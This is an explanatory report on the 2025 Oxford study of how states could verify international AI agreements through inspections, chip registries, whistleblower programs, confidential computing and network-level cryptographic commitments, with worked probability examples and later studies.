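# The Oxford Proposals for Verifying International AI Agreements, from Inspections to Hardware

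## What does the Oxford report propose, and in what order?

International agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) would commit states to rules about how they build, use or share AI systems. Verification is any process that parties to such an agreement use to assess each other's compliance. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines which agreements states could verify, with what tools, and how soon those tools could be ready. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, published the study on 3 July 2025.

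The report's 27 authors work mostly at universities, think tanks and AI safety organizations, and they do not necessarily endorse every claim in it. They reviewed the literature and held informal conversations across several disciplines, including cryptography, machine learning and international relations. They ran no experiments and built no equipment, so their timelines of months or years are informed estimates.

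Harack and colleagues' main conclusion is that states could already verify many AI agreements. Within a few years of serious effort, states could also verify rules about what happens inside data centers, where developers train and run large AI models. Detailed rules for mobile devices that carry AI, especially weapons, face technical and political obstacles that the researchers expect to last. Near-term research and policy work would make later agreements cheaper and safer to verify. All of this presumes political will, without which Harack and colleagues expect AI computations to remain largely unverifiable.

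### Why a state might refuse a deal it wants

Two states might both prefer that neither trains a certain kind of AI system, yet both train it anyway. Game theory models this situation as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player either cooperates or defects. Both do better when both cooperate than when both defect, but each does best by defecting while the other cooperates, so rational players who meet only once defect. Players who meet repeatedly can sustain cooperation, because a cheat can expect punishment in later rounds. This requires each player to be able to tell whether the other has defected, and Harack and colleagues base their case for verification on that requirement.

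A textbook version of the game shows how much depends on the speed of detection. Let R be the payoff per round when both cooperate, T the payoff for cheating a partner who cooperates, and P the payoff when both defect, with T > R > P. Let δ be the probability that another round will follow. Suppose a cheat escapes notice for k rounds, after which the other player defects for good. Cheating then pays T for k rounds and P ever after, while honesty pays R throughout. Honesty is at least as good as cheating only if

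δᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. If δ is 0.8, cooperation holds with a detection lag of three rounds (0.8³ is about 0.51) but fails with a lag of four (0.8⁴ is about 0.41). If nobody ever detects the cheating, the left-hand side falls to zero and no deal holds, even if both players want one.

Harack and colleagues add that frequent interaction and quick responses bring δ closer to 1, so even fairly impatient states can keep a bargain. The mechanism also requires punishment after detection, but they mostly leave enforcement aside.

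The history they cite loosely fits the model. States did not conclude the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had solved its verification problem, which took decades. They accepted the Biological Weapons Convention with no verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. How much verification a treaty needs therefore depends on how much a state could gain by cheating undetected, and with AI that could be a great deal. Harack and colleagues also acknowledge a gloomier reading of the record, in which states have never significantly restrained a strategically important military technology that had no substitute. Better verification would remove one obstacle to such restraint but would not give states a reason to want it.

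### What the inspected state has to give away

In the Oxford report's terminology, the Prover is the state trying to show that it complies, and the Verifier is the state or institution that checks. Under many treaties, each party would play both roles. Unilateral verification, for example by satellite or espionage, does not need the Prover's help. Cooperative verification requires the Prover to help, for example by admitting inspectors or installing monitoring equipment.

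Unilateral checks have sometimes been enough to verify an agreement. The naval powers of the early twentieth century assumed that nobody could hide a fleet under construction. Every nuclear arms control agreement before the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles, also relied on such checks. Data centers are harder to monitor from outside. A satellite image can show roughly how large one is, but not whether its chips are training a forbidden model or running a permitted one. Spies may learn more, but not reliably, and a government that publishes their findings risks revealing how it got them.

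The remaining option, cooperation, faces what Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff. The information that proves a state's compliance can also make that state less secure. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security apparatus to attack his regime. The problem is worse when the information is more sensitive, when a check reveals more than it needs to, and when the rival doesn't already know what the check reveals. A check that revealed only whether a state was complying would avoid the tradeoff altogether. Much of the Oxford proposal is an attempt to get close to that ideal with cryptography and purpose-built hardware.

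### Why the checks start from chips

A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it. Proving that it lacks one is much harder, because the Verifier has to rule out every place where the capability might be hidden. It is similarly hard to prove that a state has no secret laboratories, undeclared staff or parallel computer systems, because inspecting a declared research team may reveal nothing about an undeclared one.

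Arms control treaties address this partly by having states declare their sites and activities, so a Verifier who finds a single discrepancy has evidence of a breach. Verifiers also look for omissions using other sources, such as satellite images. Where a forbidden activity depends on a finite resource, they can check how much of it a state has accounted for and so limit how much could be in hidden use.

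The main reason to base checks on compute is that verifiers can subtract the compute they have accounted for from the total. Compute here means the AI-specialized chips on which developers train and run models, and the processing capacity those chips supply. Chips are physical and countable, and they come from a narrow supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates the manufacture of those chips.

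The other ingredients of AI are harder to track than chips. Anyone can copy data, and its owner cannot credibly show that no copy exists. Algorithms may be extremely sensitive secrets, and controlling them would mean controlling the people who know them. Listing everyone who knows a given fact is far harder than listing every cutting-edge chip. *Verification of Frontier AI Models* (2025), a brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board published the month before the Oxford study, also describes verification through computing power as one of the most promising routes.

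The count can still be wrong. A state might manufacture chips in secret, and the most powerful consumer graphics cards are nearly as capable as AI-specialized chips. Even an accurate count leaves a political question open. Harack and colleagues imagine a flawless system that covers 80 percent of a state's hardware, and argue that how much the other 20 percent should worry its rivals depends on the treaty's purpose.

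### Four pessimistic assumptions

Harack and colleagues made four pessimistic assumptions so that their conclusions would not depend on good luck. The first two are technical. One is that developers will be able to spread the training of a large model across many data centers with little loss of efficiency. Small sites would then matter as well as large ones, because a thousand modest computing jobs could be parts of one forbidden project. The other is that algorithms may improve rapidly, so that the same amount of compute produces much greater capability and a limit set in a treaty can soon be out of date.

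The political assumptions are that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive work, and that future treaties may have to cover even that work in detail. A verification method therefore has to be acceptable to organizations that need secrecy, not just to commercial cloud providers.

Harack and colleagues make these four assumptions because a scheme that works under all of them should also work under easier ones. But the assumptions also tilt the analysis towards hardware. Harack and colleagues accept that a broader range of tools would work for less sensitive activity, so a treaty limited to commercial models could use methods that they consider too weak or too revealing for an army. Whether the assumptions have held up since 2025 is discussed later.

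### Five families of agreement

The study sorts possible agreements by what it would take to check them. It doesn't assess whether they are wise or likely. The ratings below are the authors' approximate judgements, and "today" means mid-2025.

| Family | Example | If implemented today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
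| Transfer resources | Share AI-specialized chips | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
| Pool resources | Pool resources toward an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detect and respond to computational emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate | Regulate data center computations | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

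The deals in the top half of the table resemble ones that states have made before, for instance over civilian nuclear energy. Transfers have "political limitations" in that the sending state must find the risk of misuse tolerable. Once chips or know-how have crossed a border, the recipient has trouble proving that it has not copied, resold or diverted them, and better technology would help only slightly. Pooling is easier to check because a joint institution normally gives its members enough information to see where their contributions went.

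The ratings change for rules about computation, which have few precedents. Regulating data centers goes from "No" to "Yes", the largest change in the table, and Harack and colleagues give it most of their attention. They do not expect it to take the full five years. They estimate that a "crash program" covering a small number of key data centers might need about one year, and a more robust system covering more compute between one and three years of intense work.

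Emergency preparation requires much the same view into data centers, and possibly a way to halt dangerous AI systems. It is rated "Maybe" because an adversary could abuse the ability to halt these systems in wartime, while a veto over its use might mean it was never used. Weapons remain near the bottom because almost any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy develop countermeasures. Even a "Yes" in the table does not mean certainty, since no arms control agreement has ever been perfectly verifiable.

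### The order of readiness

Harack and colleagues list priorities for research and policy in their conclusion but do not arrange them in phases. In an appendix on gradual implementation, they say their report "does not grapple with" the problem of designing phases that would reassure all sides. The appendix does suggest some ways to start gradually. A state could lodge its declarations in sealed digital form and open them bit by bit, or exempt a few sites or workloads at first. The parties could also have a third party do the checking before they take it over themselves.

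The Oxford study estimates how soon each kind of technique could be ready, but it doesn't set out a staged plan as some other proposals do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, has an appendix on a staged implementation that builds up to its final treaty. The sequence below is this report's interpretation of the Oxford study's estimates.

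Checks that rely on people could come soonest. A treaty might give the Verifier the right to interview staff, or give staff a safe way to report violations, and Harack and colleagues think states could create such schemes "comparatively quickly". But they do not want a high-stakes treaty to depend on these schemes, because a government can decide who learns of a violation and ensure that those people are loyal or frightened. They therefore expect whistleblower systems to help in open settings such as academic research, but not in military or secret government projects. When the stakes are high, access to staff can still add a parallel source of evidence.

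Confidential computing comes next. It is a set of hardware features that hide code and data from a machine's operator and let others confirm what code is running. Chip makers developed it for commercial customers, and some leading AI chips already have it, including Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study from the same month, lists Huawei, Graphcore and Google among the other designers that have built or announced versions, but cautions that existing implementations are probably limited.

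The lead author, Harack (2026), has since argued more firmly for starting with confidential computing, calling it "probably enough to get us started" in *AI Verification*. He pointed to a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic inspected code together and ran it on private data from more than one organization. He limited the claim to work of low or medium sensitivity, such as commercial models, because these features were not designed to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

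Off-chip mechanisms, meaning verification hardware placed anywhere except on the AI chip, would take longer because they still have to be built. The most important version here sits in network equipment and produces a cryptographic commitment to the data passing through. This commitment is a short string that does not reveal the data but lets its owner show later that the data is unchanged. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and deploy off-chip hardware in as little as several months of focused effort. The hardware can do one narrow job and does not need the most advanced manufacturing, so it is simple enough for rival states to examine, or even to produce together.

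Several months is a best case. The network-based system as a whole does not yet exist, and the Oxford researchers acknowledge that they don't know how difficult or expensive it would be at scale, or how long it would take. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a likely lead time of one to three years for a related design, a secure processor and tamper-proof enclosure for existing chips or servers. The two estimates concern different equipment, so they do not strictly conflict, but a negotiator would be unwise to plan around the shorter one.

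New on-chip mechanisms, which are features built into the AI chip itself, come last. Creating them might require help from companies such as Nvidia and Huawei, which guard their designs closely. A rival could not confirm the full contents of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Even after the parties agreed on a design, the new chips would take several years to make up a meaningful share of the world's compute. Harack and colleagues see "no obvious solution" to these difficulties, so they prefer to rely on existing on-chip features and put new equipment elsewhere.

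The order is complicated by the fact that both the confidential-computing scheme and the network scheme depend on a neutral data center, a facility that the parties build, inspect and secure together so that they can run compliance checks on secret data there. Harack and colleagues believe that construction could plausibly start at once, but they also report that the facility's security problems have no publicly known robust solution, and they treat its feasibility as a major crux for the whole field. Chips with the right features may already be on sale, but the system that would make those features useful between rival governments has not been built.

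The Oxford report proposes inspections first and hardware-based verification later, but inspectors remain necessary at every hardware stage. Someone has to confirm that the machines in a data center are the declared ones before anyone can trust what they produce. New chip features are the option the authors like least.

The order in which tools become ready also differs from the order in which work on them has to start. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* distinguishes mechanisms that states could introduce quickly, given the will, from those that need long preparation, such as secure hardware. Similarly, work on the equipment that let American inspectors check missiles leaving a Soviet factory began years before the two sides signed the INF Treaty.

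## What can inspectors, interviews and whistleblowers establish now?

An inspector who walks through a data center can see the building's layout, the machines and the cables between them. Harack and colleagues think a visit would reveal very little else. A developer's secrets are in its models, data and code, which nobody can read by looking at a server. The tradeoff between transparency and security should therefore be milder than in a weapons factory, where a trained visitor might learn something useful at a glance.

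This holds only if nothing more sensitive is nearby. Harack and colleagues advise states to start keeping AI data centers apart from advanced weapons and the plants that make them, because moving equipment later to open a site to inspectors would cost time and money. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart give similar advice in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Separation does not solve the problem of the military's own AI chips, because an army may object to a rival knowing where they are, even if there is little to see inside the building.

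The main precedent is the INF Treaty, under which American and Soviet inspectors visited sites far more sensitive than a server hall. The rules took a long time to negotiate, and in December 1989 the two governments were still agreeing on how to carry out the inspections. Negotiators can also control in detail what an inspector learns. Under nuclear inspection protocols, inspectors may weigh an object or measure its outside instead of looking at it directly, and the host may cover parts of it with a shroud.

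An inspection would prove less under an AI treaty than it did under the INF Treaty, under which a single hidden missile would have been a breach. An AI treaty would probably leave most chips legal and restrict what they compute. An inspector can confirm that the declared machines are present and connected as declared, but cannot see what they are computing. An inspector also cannot check the inside of an advanced chip without destroying it.

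### How much would inspectors have to check?

AI chips are also more numerous than missiles. Harack and colleagues cite an industry estimate that Nvidia alone shipped about 3.76 million data center graphics chips in 2023. Inspectors could not examine all of the world's AI chips every few weeks, and even checking one large data center in detail once would be a substantial job.

Harack and colleagues therefore give inspectors three tasks. Inspectors would check all the hardware in a data center once, at the start. They would reinspect small parts of it when the operator repairs or replaces equipment, or when the Verifier requests an inspection of a particular site, called a challenge inspection. They might also make random visits if some checks on the chips can only be done on site. Citing 2023 calculations by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, Harack and colleagues judge that a reasonable number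 of inspectors could do all this.

Maintenance could make that estimate less reliable. AI chips fail often and operators want to replace them quickly, but a replacement made without an inspector present is an opportunity to cheat. Nobody has yet worked out how much requiring an inspector would delay replacements. A state might also request a challenge inspection for reasons unrelated to the treaty, so the agreement would have to limit which sites a Verifier can name.

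Random checks are efficient because large-scale cheating is hard to hide from a sample. Suppose that a Prover has altered a share f of its chips, and that an inspector picks n chips at random. Each pick misses the altered chips with probability 1 − f, so all n picks miss them with probability of about (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one altered chip is therefore about

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If the Prover has altered 1 percent of the chips, checking 300 of them will find at least one altered chip about 95 percent of the time. This works almost as well in a data center with a million chips as in one with ten thousand. If only 0.1 percent are altered, the same confidence requires about 3,000 checks.

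Cheating must also be detected soon enough for a treaty to hold. If inspectors spread the 300 checks evenly over three monthly visits, they have about a 63 percent chance of catching the cheat by the end of the first visit and 87 percent by the end of the second.

The formula holds only if inspectors recognize every altered chip they pick. If they recognize only half, the 300 checks succeed 78 percent of the time instead of 95 percent. Inspectors may almost never recognize a change buried inside an advanced chip, and then a larger sample barely helps. They also need a complete list to sample from, because they can't select a chip that the Prover never declared.

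Harack and colleagues caution that random inspection, though a serious obstacle to cheating that requires changes to many machines, gives little protection where one altered device is enough. An example is a component that lets an outsider into a group of chips handling large amounts of unencrypted data. If one device in 100,000 is compromised, 300 random checks have a 0.3 percent chance of picking it, and a 95 percent chance would take 95,000 checks. To counter that threat, the parties would have to supervise the manufacture of the critical equipment or make it simple enough to examine completely.

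### Seals, cameras and chip registries

Inspectors can establish the state of a data center only on the day they visit. To check that nothing changes afterward, the parties could put tamper-evident seals on the hardware, watch the entrances and exits, and install cameras, acoustic detectors, radar and motion sensors. These measures would detect someone opening a rack but not what the chips were computing. Harack and colleagues believe that such monitoring, done correctly, would not affect the Prover's security.

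Doing this correctly takes a good deal of work. The same study warns that detailed power readings, taken 1,000 times a second, can leak data from a chip even when the chip uses confidential computing. Precisely timestamped sensor readings could also help an enemy locate a military data center. Small transmitters and drones make hidden equipment easier to smuggle in than it was during the Cold War.

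The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear technology to weapons, uses inspection methods that could help verify AI agreements. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a study led by Mauricio Baker of the research organization RAND, describes several. IAEA inspectors read the logs of their monitoring devices on site, under the owner's supervision, so the devices don't need to transmit anything. They also visit facilities during construction to check for hidden rooms or pipes. Visiting data centers during construction could similarly rule out concealed rooms full of undeclared chips.

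A chip registry would extend the count beyond a single building. It would list each AI chip by a unique identifier, along with its owner and perhaps its location, and owners would update it whenever they sold a chip. Some chips, including Nvidia's H100, already contain a secret cryptographic key that could serve as an identifier, but experts doubt that these keys are safe from a capable state. Harack and colleagues suggest that glitter glue might work if occasional physical checks are enough. The glitter dries in a random pattern that is hard to copy, and an inspector can compare it with an earlier photograph.

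Scher and Thiergart estimate that states could have a chip registry in less than a year. New chips would be easier to register because fewer than 20 facilities fabricate the most advanced ones. Millions of older chips are already in use, and Scher and Thiergart know of no central record of them. The first registry would therefore depend on self-reporting, manufacturers' help and intelligence work, and it would probably have gaps.

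A more recent comparison with the IAEA is less encouraging. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the agency uses to evaluate states. One is the physical inventory listing, in which a nuclear facility lists all its nuclear material by type, quantity, form and location. The agency compares the list with its own measurements to see whether anything is missing. The AI equivalent would be a confidential report of all the hardware in a data center, from chips to cooling systems. Krawec rates its feasibility as low because a central body would need the power to demand the report.

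The two ratings measure different things. Scher and Thiergart rate a tool by how long it would take to set up, assuming strong political will, while Krawec rates it lower if the institution it needs does not exist. A registry is easy to design, but it would be ready within a year only if states quickly agreed on who could compel companies to fill it in.

Even a perfect chip registry would establish less than a nuclear inventory does. Many IAEA tools measure nuclear material, and a full account of a country's plutonium is strong evidence that it is not building a bomb. Chips have no comparable signature and look much like other computer equipment from a distance. A full account of them shows who holds them but not how their owners use them.

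### Looking for sites that nobody declared

Registries and inspections both start from what a state has declared, so the Verifier also needs ways to find omissions. Satellite images, including infrared ones, can reveal large buildings and the heat they give off. Data on electricity supply can point to power use that no declared site explains. A suspicious building could then be grounds for a challenge inspection.

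Power grids are strategic targets, so few states would hand over a detailed map of theirs. Harack and colleagues consider a secure computer that would compare the Prover's declared grid with the Verifier's own estimate and release only the result. But the Verifier could choose inputs that made the results reveal where the large loads were, and the Prover might learn how much the Verifier's spies knew. They list this as a problem for further research.

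Scher and Thiergart prefer to track AI chips from the factory onwards and to use searches for secret data centers as a backup. The world has tens of thousands of data centers, of which probably only a small fraction hold AI chips, and a state could hide AI chips among other computers. Searching might work if the treaty concerned only sites with more than about 50,000 AI chips. But if developers can train a model across many small sites, the Verifier would need to find those too.

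Collecting public information requires no one's permission, and Krawec rates a database of it as the most feasible of the three tools she discusses in detail. The IAEA's version automatically gathers news reports, scientific papers, social media posts and other material twice a day, and analysts confirm or discard each item. An AI version could track model releases, patents and hardware shipments. It would always be incomplete, and a careful government would try to keep a secret project out of it. Its main use would be to provide leads and evidence against false declarations.

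Krawec attributes the IAEA's success to this kind of cross-checking. The agency compares each state's reports with inspectors' findings and information from other sources, and it draws a conclusion about each state roughly once a year. Baker and colleagues point out that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence services, so an AI inspectorate might depend on them as well.

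Hiding a site also creates witnesses. For example, a state could build a data center under water to escape satellites, but few companies have experience doing this. Employees of the companies involved would know about the project.

### What staff could reveal

IAEA inspectors can already interview declared nuclear personnel. An AI treaty could require interviewees to tell the truth, but an interview helps only if the person knows something relevant and is willing to share it. Harack and colleagues think interviews across an organization could give fairly high certainty when little is at stake. States may refuse interviews when the stakes are high, because an employee could accidentally reveal secrets unrelated to the treaty.

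The Oxford study also outlines a whistleblower program that tries to address these problems. The Prover would designate a group of people and guarantee that each knew the facts needed to answer certain questions about compliance. Each would travel separately and regularly to a secure neutral facility, where they could report a violation without the Prover listening. Because everyone in the group would go, a visit would not identify anyone as an informer.

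To protect other secrets, each visitor might answer only yes or no. The facility would pool many answers before passing the result to both sides. Pooling protects the visitors, but it leaves the Verifier with little to act on. If three people out of 200 reported a violation, the Verifier would not know where to look or whether the three were right. The treaty could also offer whistleblowers and their families permanent sanctuary in a non-aligned country.

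The program's chance of detecting a violation is calculated the same way as for random inspection. If 50 members of the group know of a violation and each has an independent 5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is about 92 percent. If only five know and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance falls to about 5 percent. A government that wants to cheat will try to reduce both the number of people who know and the chance that each one reports.

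Harack and colleagues warn that such a government could pick loyal staff and keep the forbidden project away from everyone else. It could also threaten people's families or convince them that it would identify whoever talked. The Verifier has no reliable way to rule out such threats, which is one reason the Oxford researchers would rely on these programs only in open settings.

Baker and colleagues give more attention to how a program could withstand a hostile state. They assume the Prover may have pointed cameras at employees' screens or tampered with their computers, so encrypted messages would not be safe. Relevant employees would instead have to visit a nearby office that the Verifier secures. All visits would last the same length of time, so that a whistleblower would not stand out by staying longer. The Verifier could look for impostors by checking publication records and testing whether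 visitors had the knowledge their jobs required.

Employees might not realize that their work broke the rules, so the office would also let them read the Prover's declarations about that work on a supervised computer whose screen neither side's representatives could see. An engineer who had worked on a much larger model than the declared one could then report the mismatch without knowing anything else about the project.

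The proposal gives whistleblowers more reasons to speak, including asylum and money. The United States Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, awarded about $600 million to whistleblowers in 2023. Rewards can attract false accusations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when other evidence confirms a report.

These measures address surveillance and ignorance better than loyalty, and they do little to protect relatives who remain at home. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a state might still defeat them by dividing up the work and choosing its people carefully. They are optimistic mainly because large AI projects have needed many people. Published contributor lists name 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. A secret data center would also involve builders, suppliers and finance staff.

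Those lists cover openly acknowledged commercial projects, and fewer people on a secret project would know what they were working on. The lists also date from 2024 or earlier. As AI systems take over more of the engineering, a project may need fewer people who understand it, although someone would still have to lead it and maintain the machines.

Scher and Thiergart estimate that interviews and whistleblower programs could both be ready in less than a year, since neither needs new technology. That is plausible for opening offices and starting interviews. The estimate doesn't cover how often frightened engineers would talk, and no comparable AI program exists from which to measure that.

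A program that often fails can still be worth having alongside inspections. Harack and colleagues describe two checks that a cheat could evade with probabilities of 20 percent and 5 percent. If the checks are independent, the chance of evading both is 1 percent. But inspections and interviews may not be independent, because a small, loyal team that can hide equipment from inspectors is also the most likely to keep quiet in an interview.

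## How would hardware show what a data center has computed?

Suppose a treaty bans training AI models on instructions for making chemical weapons. Two data centers each train a language model for three months, using the same chips and drawing the same power, but one includes a few thousand forbidden documents among billions of permitted ones. Neither an inspector nor an electricity meter could reveal the difference, because it exists only as data in the machines' memory. According to Harack and colleagues, even detailed power readings from inside a data center cannot yet reliably show what kind of work the chips are doing.

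The Verifier therefore needs a way to check the data itself, which the Prover will not hand over. The Oxford scheme would let the Prover compute in private and later prove exactly what it had computed. Harack and colleagues know of no system that does this today, but they believe existing hardware could come close.

### Following one training run

Before any training, inspectors confirm that the data center's machines and their connections match what was declared. The two sides then set up a digital perimeter, a boundary that no data can cross unnoticed. They could cut the building off from all outside signals or record everything that crosses the boundary. They could also use two keys, one from each side, to encrypt everything that leaves, so that neither side can read a copy alone.

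Next, the Prover prepares a training plan containing the training data, algorithm and settings. Anyone with the complete plan could reproduce the model, apart from small differences caused by the hardware. During training, the machines save a transcript that includes successive versions of the model. The Prover keeps the plan and transcript secret but gives the Verifier cryptographic commitments to them.

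A simple commitment uses a hash function H, which turns a file of any size into a short string. To commit to a file x, the Prover picks a random number r and sends the Verifier

c = H(r, x).

The random number stops the Verifier from working out x by hashing likely files and looking for a match. The Prover cannot change x later, because nobody knows a practical way to find a second file that gives the same c. But the Prover could commit to records of a run that never happened, so the Verifier must also know that the commitments came from the machines that did the training. Confidential computing and network recording are two ways to establish this.

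After training, the Prover sends the encrypted plan and transcript to the neutral data center. Computers there recompute each c from the files and compare it with the string that the Verifier already holds. They can also check that the files describe real training. They start from one saved version of the model, repeat the next stretch of training on the declared data, and check whether the result matches the next saved version. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the Verifier would choose a sample of stretches. If the Prover had left the forbidden documents out of its declaration, repeating the stretches that used them should not reproduce the saved versions.

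The Verifier then runs its own tests on the declared data. For this treaty, one test might search for weapons instructions. The Verifier would want to keep the details secret, since a full list of its search targets would be dangerous in itself and would help the Prover disguise forbidden documents. Both sides review the code before it runs, and each can hide sensitive parts from the other. Both then learn whether the run passed or failed, and the facility deletes the Prover's data in a way that both can confirm.

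If automated tests raise a suspicion but can't resolve it, a human assessor could examine some of the data inside the facility and report only a single yes or no. Because the assessor would remember the data, Harack and colleagues consider restrictions on assessors afterwards. These range from a multi-year ban on working for states or major AI companies to, in extreme cases, years of living in isolation.

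A check after training comes late, since the Prover may already have the forbidden model. The neutral data center could instead examine the training plan first, and only then issue a digital license that unlocks the training hardware. Another option is to encrypt the finished model with both sides' keys, so that the Prover cannot use it until the Verifier releases its key. This would let the Verifier withhold access to a model that may have cost the Prover a great deal to train.

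### Commitments from existing chips

Confidential computing can tie commitments to particular machines because the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private key from these numbers, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. As the machine starts, it hashes each layer of its software and signs the result. This signed report, called a remote attestation, lets a distant Verifier confirm what code is running before either side sends any data. That code can then produce commitments to everything it reads and writes.

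A recent pilot came close to the neutral data center's role in the scheme, which is to let one side run secret tests on the other side's secret model. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) ran Google DeepMind's proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on safety-test prompts that no model had processed before. Google did not see the prompts, and the nonprofit evaluator, AVERI, did not see the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. The prompts and weights both went into a protected area of a machine with an Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud. A 2024 trial of the same approach used only GPT-2, a small, old model, and five rows of test data.

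The design also lets each side hide some of its code, as long as that code calls only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out. Google's model did not fit this rule because it depended on proprietary software that would have taken too much engineering to replace. AVERI therefore could not inspect everything, and it accepted the setup knowing this. Google's own services also signed and checked the attestation report.

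A company and a friendly evaluator can accept such compromises, but rival governments probably could not. The root of trust is a harder problem for them. Trask and colleagues explain that the guarantees hold as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer do not collude. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are American companies, so a Chinese government relying on their chips would have to believe that the US government could not secretly obtain their help. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) describes a prototype for two parties that distrust each other. The prototype locks the agreed configuration before either party submits anything, but its users still need AMD's keys to confirm that the hardware is genuine.

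The slowdown from this protection is now fairly small on a single server. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared protected and unprotected runs on a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips. Well-configured systems lost about 1 to 3 percent of their speed when running models and 10 to 13 percent when training them. The calculations barely slowed, and the slowdown in training came from encrypting traffic between the chips.

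Badly configured software lost 30 to 40 percent of its performance. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) also reports losses on ordinary software of about 10 percent on one Blackwell chip and 26 percent on a much faster one. The faster chip sped up everything except the encrypted path between the chip and the rest of the machine.

Asad and Grunseid work for a vendor, Confidential.ai, and did not test whether the protection would withstand an attack. They also did not measure training across several servers, which any frontier model requires. The protected mode blocks the usual fast path between servers, so data must go through the main processors instead. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* judged the technology better suited to checks on a single chip than to proving what happened in a whole frontier training run. The June results extend that range to eight chips, but not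 to a cluster of thousands.

Physical attack is a greater worry than speed. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a trend towards products that sacrifice resistance to physical attack for low overhead. This may suit a cloud customer who trusts the provider's guards, but under a treaty the party suspected of cheating owns the data center. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point out that chip security has mostly protected users from others, while a treaty would have to treat the users as possible attackers. Inspections and seals would have to provide much of the physical protection that the chips lack.

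### Commitments from the network

The Oxford scheme strictly needs confidential computing only in the neutral data center. In the Prover's own data center, equipment on the network cables could produce the commitments instead. The Prover would keep a full copy of the traffic, and the Verifier would receive only a stream of hashes. Chips that train a model together exchange too much data to record in full, so the equipment would sit at the edge of the data center and perhaps of each pod (a group of dozens to hundreds of chips that work as a unit).

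*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a design for such a device. One part overwrites the fields in each data packet where the Prover could hide a message, and sends packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries as little information as possible. Another part hashes the contents. Passive optical splitters, which divide a beam of light between two fibers, let each side watch the other's equipment without being able to interfere. When the device needs a random number, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two so that neither side controls the result.

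This design relies on the physics of splitting light, which a government can check more easily than the inside of a foreign chip, so it does not require both sides to trust any single processor. The Verifier would need to challenge only a random sample of records, as with inspections.

The device has not been built yet. A simulation of it ran at about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits per second. Other engineers have built similar packet-cleaning equipment that runs at full speed, and Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team to need a few months for a demonstration.

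The design's main weakness is the text that the models produce. Repeating an AI calculation can give slightly different results, so the checks must tolerate small differences. A Prover could use this tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits in each token, which is a word or part of one. In a data center with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that adds up to

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second.

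At that rate, the Prover could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is the worst case, in which every chip is fully busy and the Prover controls all the output. Software that makes the calculations exactly repeatable would prevent much of this smuggling, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released such software in 2026.

The design also covers data centers that serve customers. It records only what enters and leaves, so it would not stop a secret training run inside, but it would make the results hard to get out. To follow the training run described above, the parties would need more recorders inside the building. They would also need to rule out hidden transmitters and any other way around the device.

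### Why run both

Confidential computing can show what code ran on a chip, but only on machines that use it. Network recording works even with old or untrusted chips, though it captures only what passes through the cables. If the parties used both, a Prover that wanted to cheat would have to defeat two unrelated roots of trust and produce two false records that agreed.

Sensors could add another check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that trusted computers confirm how much computation the declared work required, and that the parties compare this with a total estimated from power meter readings. A higher estimate would suggest that some work was not declared. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) applies a related idea to an Nvidia H200 chip, using the electric current it draws.

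Harack and colleagues warn that combining cryptographic systems can create new faults. For example, the neutral data center needs keys to read encrypted network records. If the chips encrypted that traffic with their permanent private keys, the Prover would have to hand over the keys that protect its machines, so each job needs its own keys. Both methods also depend on physical inspection, because a hidden computer with its own outside connection could evade them.

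### Why new chip features come last

A check built into every AI chip would be as close to the computation as possible. O'Gara and colleagues describe chips that would sign a record of how much work they had done, connect only to a limited number of other chips, or stop working unless their license was renewed. Some of these functions might need only a software update. Others would need new chip designs, which would take a long time, so O'Gara and colleagues see particular value in methods that work on existing chips.

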